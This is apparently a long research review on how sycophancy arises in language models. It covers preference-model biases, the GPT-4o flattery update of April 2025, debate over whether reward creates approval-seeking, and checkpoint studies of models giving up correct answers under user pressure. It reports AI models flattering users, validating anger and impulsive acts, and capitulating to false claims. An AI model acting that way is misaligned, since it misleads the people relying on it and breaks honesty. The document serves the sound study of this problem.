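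For each of a set of factual questions, the researchers had public preference models score 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model that had been through SFT and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-*N*). As *N* grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell where corrections had, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the kind of answer the reward favours controls whether agreement rises or falls. The 30 to 40% figure is less informative about normal training, because the researchers had instructed a model to agree or to correct, and its answers may differ from those it would write unprompted.

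The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of each answer that endorses a false belief:

*λ* = max(0, *β* × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)),

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of exp(*r*/*β*) over agreeing and correcting answers. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the old one, this produces the one closest to the normal result of RLHF. In the poem example *λ* is exactly 1, which cancels the advantage and returns flattery to 20%. It would not go below 20%, so any flattery that the model inherited would remain.

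Applying the penalty also requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a model agrees through selective framing. The model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score in best-of-*N* selection.

### What raters favoured in 2023

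Before this theory existed, Sharma and colleagues looked for the bias in real preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They used the labels to predict which answer people preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

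Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, although not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can magnify a small preference. If flattering answers win 56% of the time, they have a reward advantage of 0.24 units, which would raise flattery from 20% to 29% with *β* at 0.5 and to 74% with *β* at 0.1.

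Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3, the chosen responses showed less deference to users' wrong answers and repeated fewer misattributions of poems. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeated misattributions and feedback biased toward users' opinions both increased. One likely reason for the mixed results is that the preference model rewarded truth as well as agreement. Agreeing with a factual error can therefore lower a response's score overall, but overpraise for an argument is harder for the preference model to detect.

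This doesn't explain why misattributions fell under one method and rose under the other. But the experiments used different starting models and prompts, and the covariance in Shapira and colleagues' formula depends on what the starting model tends to write. The same preference model can therefore push two models in opposite directions.

A further experiment tested whether preference models score well-written flattery above the truth. For 266 common misconceptions, the researchers compared corrections with answers that convincingly agreed with the misconception. The Claude 2 preference model scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This partly reflects length and polish, because people had written the bare corrections without any explanation, while the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. The model usually scored corrections that explained the mistake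 above the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answers higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed to its sycophancy. They also noted that training with a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but it remained.

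### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of reward increasing sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of extreme flattery. Lambert reports one in which a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

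OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update had added fresher data, changes to memory and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

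This could happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores flattery one unit below frankness and thumbs ratings score it one unit above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, flattery has a net disadvantage of 0.6 units, and with *β* at 0.5 its rate falls from 20% to 7%. If the primary signal has only 40% of the weight, flattery has a net advantage of 0.2 units and its rate rises from 20% to 27%.

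The thumbs signal is also an extreme case of the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues warn about, because the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer. According to the first account, OpenAI was already using thumbs ratings to shape its models, so April's change may have been to use them directly as a reward. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe took the second account to mean that OpenAI had not used the ratings this way before, and he considered it risky.

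OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, which the update had also trained on, so a model that had learned to collect thumbs-up would do well. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The company later called this "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

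The episode shows that post-training changes can make the same product much more sycophantic in a single update. It doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also doesn't show where the flattery first came from, since reward could have strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had. To measure how much flattery each training stage adds, researchers need to compare checkpoints.

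### Does rewarded flattery become a search for approval?

The formula gives the probability of each answer but not the computation inside the model that produces it. A model might flatter in 65% of its replies out of habit, because it aims to please the user, or because it aims for a high score, and all three would satisfy the formula equally well.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning usually doesn't make a system pursue reward for its own sake, though people often assume it does. In Turner's example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no particular reason to seize the button, because thoughts about it played no part in the decisions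 that training strengthened. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A flattering assistant would qualify if it would rather get a high score for a reply the user hated than a low score for one the user loved.

Turner answers the objection that training selects models that earn a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot's goal is the only red object in the room, rewarding it for reaching the goal also rewards it for reaching red objects. Turner cites evolution as a precedent.

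Some researchers think Turner's argument covers too few cases. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. For instance, some algorithms pursue reward directly by estimating the future reward of each action and choosing the highest. Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a model's behaviour directly without such planning. These include PPO, the algorithm that RLHF commonly uses, so the objection doesn't defeat Turner's argument as it applies to ordinary preference training.

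Pretraining creates a more serious difficulty, which Turner acknowledged not having analysed. The robot starts without any idea of reward, but a language model has read about teachers' grades, customer ratings and people who crave approval, so it may reason about what a rater wants to hear before preference training begins. If that reasoning leads to high-scoring answers, training can strengthen it along with the praise. Turner's account allows for this. On that account, someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be becomes more inclined to pursue reward. A drive that arose this way would be partly inherited, since the model learned the pattern from people and preference training made it dominant.

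*The behavioral selection model* treats reward-seeking as only one of several motivations that training could favour equally. An aim that tends to accompany reward, such as getting developers to say good things about the model, can also gain influence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and spares the model from reasoning about how to serve some further goal. *The behavioral selection model* also stresses that tendencies from pretraining still strongly influence current models, so the motivation that would earn the most reward does not necessarily become dominant. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the original account leaves out how a model's motivations may change when it reflects on them.

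Turner predicts that a trained system will probably come to pursue something that went along with reward in the past. On this view reward can create drives, although Turner's argument is sometimes taken to mean that it can't. The robot comes to pursue trash in the bin, and an assistant could well come to pursue the user's approval, which is part of its surroundings just as trash is part of the robot's. Turner's case against reward-seeking is therefore compatible with approval-seeking, but the GPT-4o episode doesn't settle whether training had created a drive for approval. OpenAI reported that the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions as well as flattering people. The model may have done all of these to win approval, or they may have been separate habits that users had each rewarded with a thumbs-up.

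## At which stage of training does flattery appear?

The most direct way to find out where a model's flattery comes from is to put the same questions to every checkpoint from its training. Most companies keep their checkpoints private, but a few open projects publish one after each stage, and several research groups tested these in 2026. Their headline results conflict. One group found that base models gave in to users more often than the finished assistants did, while another found that base models hardly gave in at all. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the user said to the model and how each group counted the answers.

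### How much is in place before preference training

Yang and colleagues followed three families of open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. They gave the checkpoints three tests. In SycEval, the model answers 500 maths questions and 500 medical ones, and a simulated user argues for a different answer. The score is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. The opinion test reuses Perez and colleagues' biographies and two-option questions, so a neutral score is 50%. The third test averages four measures from *ELEPHANT*, covering validation, hedging and acceptance of the user's framing.

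| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| *ELEPHANT* | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
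| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through outcome training after preference training. SmolLM3's developers instead merged the preference-trained checkpoint with an earlier one built for long documents.

In every row, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and three of those four are OLMo 3 rows. This is good evidence against the common view that most sycophancy begins in preference training, at least in these models.

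The 92% figure slightly overstates how much of the flattery was present after SFT, because a neutral model would score 50% on the opinion test, not zero. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so the SFT checkpoint had 83% of the later excess. OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint had only 68% of the released model's excess.

Most of OLMo 3's late rise came during outcome training, when its agreement with users' opinions went from 81.8% to 93.5%. On political questions alone, agreement went from 75% to 93%. A reward for correct sums or working software shouldn't favour agreeing with someone's politics, so the rise may be a side effect of something else the model learned. Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points at the same stage. The developers published the prompts and rewards for outcome training but not the models' answers, so Yang and colleagues couldn't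 search those answers for the cause.

The *ELEPHANT* averages combine behaviours that appear at different stages of training. In coherent replies to requests for advice, the base models offered emotional validation 37 to 47% of the time and the SFT checkpoints 65 to 84%, compared with 19% for people. But the base models already accepted the user's framing in more than 90% of coherent replies, compared with 63% for people. This suggests that the excess acceptance of framing, which Cheng and colleagues couldn't trace to preference data, mostly arises before post-training. The figures are rough because only 31 to 48% of the base models' replies to these requests were coherent enough to count.

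In OLMo 3, preference training then raised validation from 74.0% to 87.6% on Reddit posts where the forum had blamed the poster, but lowered acceptance of the poster's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. That fits preference data that rewards validating posters but not accepting their framing. In the other two model families, however, preference training lowered validation on these posts by 5 to 10 points, so the effect depends on the training recipe.

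### Why base models score so high on SycEval

On SycEval, all three base models gave up correct answers more often than their SFT checkpoints did. If base models are naturally prone to flattery, post-training seems to have reduced it. But the simulated user didn't only object; every rebuttal also named a specific wrong answer. The rebuttals came in four versions: a plain assertion, a claim of expertise, an invented explanation and an invented academic citation. The researchers presented each version both after the model's answer and, in a fresh prompt, before the question.

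For a base model, the first kind of prompt is a transcript in which someone corrects an answer, followed by the words "Revised Answer:", and the second is a document that opens with a note giving the answer to the question below. Few documents that contain the words "Revised Answer:" go on to repeat the original answer. A base model that changes its answer may just be predicting the document well, so the high scores are weak evidence that it learned to please people.

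The effect of SFT also differed by subject, which the pooled scores don't show. SFT lowered the rate on maths questions by 27 to 30 points in all three families, but raised it on medical questions by 3 to 20 points. Perhaps the fine-tuned models could rework a sum to check the user's answer, but had no similar way to check a medical claim. SmolLM3 also went through mid-training, a shorter stage between pretraining and SFT, which in this case used examples of reasoning. Its SycEval score fell from 65.9% to 24.5% during that stage, then more than doubled during SFT. If one compares only the base and SFT checkpoints, SFT appears to have reduced the behaviour.

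Yang and colleagues also tried to trace sycophancy to the training data. They compared the network's internal activity when its answer agreed with the user and when it did not, and took the average difference as a direction in the network's internal state. Adding this direction to SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 made their replies more sycophantic. The researchers then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family came from SFT.

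That result is less convincing than the tests of behaviour. One of the highest-scoring datasets contains maths problems about named characters, such as Mr. Johnson, a farmer who weighs his cows. The direction seems to respond to a pleasant tone and the presence of people as well as to flattery. Counting examples also understates the effect of preference training, which shows the model a preferred answer beside a rejected one and strengthens whatever distinguishes the preferred answer. In all three families, the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones did.

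### Separating influence from certainty

There is a more general problem with counting changed answers. A model may keep its answer because the user's opinion has little influence on it, or because it was so certain to begin with that even a strong influence wasn't enough. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* separates the two with three quantities. For a multiple-choice question, the *gap* is the lead of the model's own answer over the answer that the user suggests:

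gap = ln P(own answer) − ln P(suggested answer).

The *push* is the amount of that lead which the suggestion removes:

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it.

A *flip* happens when the suggested answer becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives the correct option, C, a probability of 60% and a wrong option, B, 20%. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap is ln 3, or 1.10. When the user adds, "I think the answer is B," C falls to 40% and B rises to 45%. The gap is now −0.12, so the push was 1.22, and the model's answer changes to B. Now suppose the finished assistant gives C 95% and B 1%. The same push divides the odds by about 3.4, from 95 to 1 down to 28 to 1, and the assistant still answers C. It looks much more independent than the base model, although the user's opinion influenced both equally.

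The researchers measured these quantities at 13 checkpoints from OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Post-training made the gap between a model's first and second choices about 2 to 20 times as large but barely changed accuracy on most of the question sets. Because of this larger gap, post-trained models flipped less often than their base models when a user stated a wrong opinion alongside the question, even where the push was no smaller. A large gap also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

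De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, made almost the same division. They tested 56 models, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on factual questions with a correct and a plausible wrong answer. Post-training again worked mainly by increasing the correct answer's lead over the wrong one. It usually made large models harder to mislead, but it could make small models easier to mislead.

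The kind of pressure also mattered a lot. On average, an expert's endorsement of the wrong answer flipped 55% of answers, a random person's testimonial 46%, and an offer of money 33%. A user's own opinion flipped 17% if the user was very unsure and 47% if the user was very sure. Fewer than 1% flipped when users described themselves as a child or a professor but endorsed no answer, so the models were responding to the endorsement of an answer rather than to the user's status alone.

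De Marez and colleagues also found that larger base models had larger leads for the correct answer but were slightly more sensitive to pressure. This may help explain why Perez and colleagues saw larger models agree more with users' opinions, since opinion questions have no correct answer whose growing lead could offset the extra sensitivity.

### Deference is already in base models

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* compared sources of influence using 40 kinds of sentence that named an answer. The sentences varied in who endorsed the answer, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. Every base model already gave some sources more weight than others. For instance, a professor in the field influenced these models more than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time." The paper then tested whether ten such comparisons came out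 the same way in a base model and in the assistant built from it. Across five lineages and four sets of questions, the results matched in 196 of 200 cases.

So deference to a claim in the prompt doesn't need post-training. It is less clear whether this deference counts as flattery. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the user's opinion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by only about 2.7 beyond the effect of a bare mention. A good text predictor should show some effect like this, since text stating that the answer is B will often go on to answer B.

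But the ranking doesn't fully follow reliability. On general-knowledge questions, a user who insisted on an answer swayed the models more than a professor did, even when the professor also insisted. This looks more like someone avoiding an argument, although a model could also take "I insist" as an instruction.

Post-training mostly made these effects larger. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, naming a professor or the user as the source had an effect two to four units larger than a bare mention, enough to multiply the odds by between 7 and 55. In the Llama 3.1 models, the effects stayed about the same as in their base model. All of the models learned to discount a source described as unreliable, but only slightly, so post-training mainly taught them to believe people more rather than to judge whom to believe.

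### Capitulation to a bare objection comes later

The results were different when the model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This reply gives no reason to change the answer and suggests no alternative. The researchers could test only three base models this way, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter. They sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by how firmly the model held them. The base models gave up almost none of their correct answers in the firmest fifth and at most 20% in the others, except for Qwen2.5, which gave up more in its two least firm fifths.

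Every post-trained checkpoint dropped more of its correct answers than its base model did at every level of certainty. The released models dropped more than half of their low-certainty correct answers, and Llama 3.1's assistant dropped nearly all of them. Post-trained models dropped fewer high-certainty answers, but they still dropped between 6% and 52% of the correct answers in the most certain fifth.

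Capitulation had already appeared by SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most and preference training reduced the rate, whereas in OLMo 2 the rate grew at every stage. Blank and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that capitulation grows mainly during preference training. These results are compatible if the training recipes differ, but they rule out a single answer for all models.

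When the user's reply named a wrong answer ("I think the answer is B"), the post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had got right. The same sentence placed before the question flipped only 12 to 52%. If the models treated the user's opinion as evidence of a fixed strength, it should divide the odds of their original answer by a fixed factor, overturning weak answers but not strong ones. But OLMo 2's post-trained checkpoints gave up all of their firmest answers, and the Llama 3.1 and Mistral assistants gave up nearly all of theirs. The researchers call this compliance. Qwen2.5's assistant came closer to weighing the opinion as evidence, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

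Base models also change their answers when an objection names an alternative. Llama 3.1's base model accepted the alternative about half the time, however confident it had been in its own answer. This fits the high SycEval scores, since those rebuttals always named an alternative. The base models mostly lacked a tendency to change their answers after an objection with no content.

The paper cites a conflicting result from Genadi and colleagues, in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers under a bare challenge about half the time. The difference may come from the set-up, since some studies judge free-form answers and others read the probabilities of lettered options. Format also mattered in the paper's own experiments, where the base models held out less well on one set of questions that had only two options. The paper's main results also come from a single answer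 letter and a two-turn conversation, so they provide little evidence about models that reason at length before they reply.

### Two kinds of evidence from inside the network

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about deference, that post-training creates most of the susceptibility to misleading cues. They compared five base models with their assistants, using seven kinds of cue. Four of the base models flipped their answers 0.2 to 3.9% as often as their assistants did. Llama 3.1's base model, for example, flipped 11 times and its assistant about 5,950 times.

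The choice of models can't explain the conflict, because both groups tested the base models of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Certainty can't explain it either, because base models are less certain and should therefore flip more often under the same pressure. A more likely reason is how Gupta and colleagues counted flips. They gave base models the same prompts as the assistants, and counted a flip only if the model answered correctly without the cue and then chose the answer that the cue favoured. They compared the number of flips, not the share of eligible questions on which a model flipped. If a base model answered few questions correctly in that format, it had few chances to flip.

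Most of their cues also had little to do with pleasing a user. Only one plainly stated the user's opinion. The others included irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers, and an invented earlier reply in which the assistant had already chosen the wrong option. A model that repeats that choice is being consistent with itself.

Gupta and colleagues took prompts on which the assistant had either flipped or resisted, and tested how well the base model's internal activity distinguished the two groups, with 0.5 being chance. For the user's opinion, the score was 0.70 with the opinion in the prompt and 0.54 without it. For five other cues, the average was 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. The base models therefore had an internal trace of deference to the user that they mostly lacked for the other cues, though they rarely acted on it in this test.

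The fifth base model, Qwen2.5, flipped 5,580 times, about 1.5 times as often as the assistant trained from it. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which may be why it already behaved like an assistant.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* describes work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who traced the directions representing several character traits, including sycophancy, through the pretraining of OLMo 3 and Apertus, a family of open Swiss models. The early directions for these traits could still steer the models after post-training.

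This is consistent with capitulation appearing late, because a model's ability to represent a flatterer doesn't determine how often the assistant will act like one. A behaviour that first appears after post-training can therefore rely on mechanisms the model inherited.

### When models start to yield in conversation

The largest of these studies, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, covers 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages. Each trial begins with a short moral story, such as one in which the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in some trials and "acceptable" in others, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then disagrees, challenges the verdict or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

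The neutral remark matters because a model may abandon a verdict without any pressure. At the end of the first stage of OLMo 3's pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model did so 46% of the time. The researchers therefore measured capitulation as

share of verdicts reversed after disagreement − share reversed after a neutral remark.

By this measure, OLMo 3 rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, just after its developers added data that included instructions. K2-Horizon, another open model, already yielded at its first published checkpoint. Apertus stayed low through pretraining and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during SFT. In most lineages, models yielded before post-training, and later training raised or lowered this tendency. The median change between base and released model was 0.11.

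OLMo 3's base model was trained on mid-training data as well as web text, so this yielding may not all come from ordinary human writing. The yielding rose most sharply when instructions entered the training data. Deference within a single message followed a different pattern. When the user called an act wrong instead of acceptable, before the model had given any verdict, the probability that the model would call it wrong rose by 66 to 68 percentage points. That effect was present before the instructions were added and hardly changed afterward. In this model, single-message deference came first, and giving way in conversation came with data that looked more like conversation. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, because Apertus's single-message deference also jumped at SFT.

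The disagreeing user in these trials stated their own verdict, which again gave the model an alternative, so these results may not contradict the finding that base models mostly withstand a bare objection. The bare challenges had a weaker effect on OLMo 3. After the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, they made it no more likely to reverse its verdict than the neutral remark did, and they had a larger effect than the remark only after the next 2,000. The challenges also ranged from "Are you sure?" to "You are so stupid." The mildest, which is closest to the objection that the other base models withstood, had barely more effect than a neutral remark. Someone else had also written the models' initial verdicts, on moral questions where the models may not have leaned strongly toward either answer.

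### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can yield to pressure equally often but on different questions. The researchers therefore measured how much pressure moved a model on each of 240 stories, then tested how well an earlier checkpoint's measurements predicted the released model's.

Some questions are easy to dislodge even without pressure, so the researchers first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's answers under neutral conditions. They then added its map and measured the improvement:

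score = 1 − (error with the map ÷ error without it).

If the first prediction leaves an error of 100 units and the map reduces it to 15, the score is 0.85. The map of Tülu 3's preference-trained checkpoint at 8 billion parameters scored roughly that. The map of another assistant built from the same Llama 3.1 base scored only 0.19.

Base models did much worse, with a median score of 0.03 across 29 lineages and none above 0.31. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 lineages, SFT checkpoints reached 0.39 to 0.89. Preference-trained checkpoints reached 0.78 to 0.97 in the lineages the researchers followed most closely, and later outcome training usually changed little. In the largest OLMo 2 model, however, most of the map formed during outcome training.

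On the cookie story, two assistants built from the same Llama 3.1 base model responded very differently to disagreement. Hermes 3 reversed its verdict 12% of the time after a neutral remark and 94% of the time after disagreement. For Meta's own assistant, the rates were 49% and 60%. A company that wants to know where its assistant is likely to give in will learn little from testing the base model or a related assistant.

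Base models do pass something on, despite their low scores. Their answers without pressure already predicted part of the final map, and the score excludes that part by design. On three of the routes, an earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers alone sometimes explained 30 to 45% of the variation. Post-training determines mostly the additional pattern that appears under pressure.

Five versions of OLMo 3 make a useful comparison because their developers trained them by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, without SFT or preference training. On these models, the base model's map scored between 0.33 and 0.94 when the researchers presented the conversation as a plain transcript. The versions trained on maths and code kept the most of the base model's pattern, and the one trained to follow instructions kept the least. Rewarding correct sums puts little pressure on a model to change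 how it treats a user who disagrees.

The size of this effect depends on the format. When the researchers used the special markers of a chat assistant instead of a plain transcript, scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.76. The five models share one base model, so the result may not hold for other model families. Still, it suggests that the particular weaknesses of ordinary assistants come largely from SFT and preference training, and that reinforcement learning does not inevitably produce them.

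The study's questions have two possible verdicts, and its main measure is the probability of a single word, so it doesn't cover other kinds of flattery, such as praise for a poem or a long reply that tactfully avoids criticism. The developers also changed the data, training method and length of training together, so a checkpoint can show when a behaviour appeared but not which change caused it.

Because SFT matters in so many of these results, it is harder to say whether flattery is inherited or created by reward. If validation jumps during SFT, it didn't come from pretraining alone. But no rater had to reward this model for it either, because SFT only trains the model to imitate examples. In these open models, other AI systems often wrote those examples.

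## What if the flattery was copied from earlier AI assistants?

A model that learns flattery by imitation may be imitating other models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and web text since about 2023 contains many conversations with AI assistants, which developers collect for pretraining. Many of the assistants that write SFT examples have also gone through preference training. If an assistant learned to flatter in 2022 because raters approved of it, a model trained in 2025 can learn the same flattery by predicting that assistant's replies, even if no rater rewards the newer model for it.

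### How copying hides the effect of reward

In the earlier worked example, preference training raised flattery of mediocre poems from 20% to 65% of replies. Suppose this model then writes the SFT examples for a second model, which copies the 65% rate exactly and then gets the same preference training. Suppose also that the second model writes the SFT examples for a third, which is trained in the same way.

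| Model | Rate after SFT | Rate after preference training | Added by preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 65% | 45 points |
| Second | 65% | 93% | 28 points |
| Third | 93% | 99% | 6 points |

Someone who tested only the third model's checkpoints would find that SFT produced nearly all its flattery. But without the raters' preferences, all three models would have stayed at 20%. Real copying is less exact, and developers may train against flattery along the way, so these figures show only that the pattern is possible. The pattern does resemble the one Yang and colleagues found across their checkpoints.

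Base models have the same problem. Yang and colleagues' list of OLMo 3's mid-training data includes reasoning written by Google's Gemini and the SFT conversations from Tülu 3, converted to plain text. OLMo 3 began to give in much more in conversation early in mid-training, so its base model may have learned to do this partly from other assistants.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reviews early tests of base models, most of which were trained on text that predates ChatGPT. When those models agreed with users' opinions, they probably learned to do so from human writing. But the evidence that base models validate users and accept their framing comes from newer models, whose training text may include the output of AI assistants.

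### Whose preferences were in the data?

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models generated a sizeable part of the SFT data they studied. Those models' training recipes are private, so the study could not measure the "possible upstream influence of preference alignment on other models."

The preference data also contained little direct human judgment. An OpenAI model judged the answers in Tülu 3's preference data. SmolLM3's developers reused that collection and had two Qwen models rewrite the answers in part of it. OLMo 3's data came mostly from an AI judge and from a rule that preferred a large model's answers to a small one's. The small effect of preference training in these models is therefore weak evidence of what effect human raters would have had.

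As a partial check, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly human-written replies to Reddit posts activated the sycophancy direction they had found inside each model. They used 1,000 pairs of replies in which readers had clearly preferred one reply. The preferred replies scored higher by 0.006 to 0.010, compared with 0.020 to 0.025 in the models' own preference data. The preferred reply scored higher in only about 52% of the Reddit pairs.

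This suggests that Reddit readers favour flattery only slightly, but it is weak evidence that human raters aren't to blame for flattery in AI assistants, because Reddit voters are mostly bystanders, whereas ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are rating replies to their own messages. The direction also picks up things other than flattery. Both Reddit replies scored far below the models' SFT data, but Yang and colleagues warn that this may reflect stylistic differences between human and AI writing.

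The SFT datasets give a similar hint. OpenAssistant and No Robots, two collections of human-written conversations, scored below the average for Tülu 3's training data, while AI-written maths problems about invented characters scored highest. But another large set of AI-written maths problems scored about as low as No Robots, so AI authorship alone doesn't explain the difference.

### Learning to capitulate from neutral answers

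A model can also pick up another model's habit from answers that don't show it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found this in their study of capitulation in OLMo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked factual multiple-choice questions and challenged the model's correct answers in eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." None of the challenges named another answer. To control for differences in knowledge, the researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 checkpoints in the study had answered correctly. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after preference training and 33.0% after outcome training.

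Yang and colleagues saw a much smaller rise at the same stage, probably because their simulated user always named a wrong answer. When Blank and colleagues added a wrong answer to the challenge, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, so preference training could hardly raise the rate further.

About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs came from a shortcut called delta learning. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer, and Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, wrote every rejected one. Nobody has to judge the individual answers, because the larger model's are usually better. But the larger model also capitulated 13.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the smaller one.

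To find out whether the student had learned this difference too, Blank and colleagues had nine models answer the same prompts. They then trained 15 new students from OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint, each on answers from a different pair of teachers. These are some of the results, including the original pair:

| Wrote the preferred answers | Wrote the rejected answers | Student's capitulation rate |
|---|---|---|
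| Qwen3-32B (capitulates 13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The first two students trained on the same answers with the labels reversed, and they capitulated 38.1% and 0.6% of the time. Across all pairs, the log of the ratio of the two teachers' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

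The researchers chose the logarithm because of how DPO works. When one teacher writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

*r*(*y*) = ln(P_preferred(*y*) / P_rejected(*y*)),

where the two probabilities are those of each teacher writing the answer *y*. The student therefore learns to favour whatever the first teacher is more likely to write than the second. The training answers contained no clear examples of capitulation, so the student must have generalised from other differences between the teachers.

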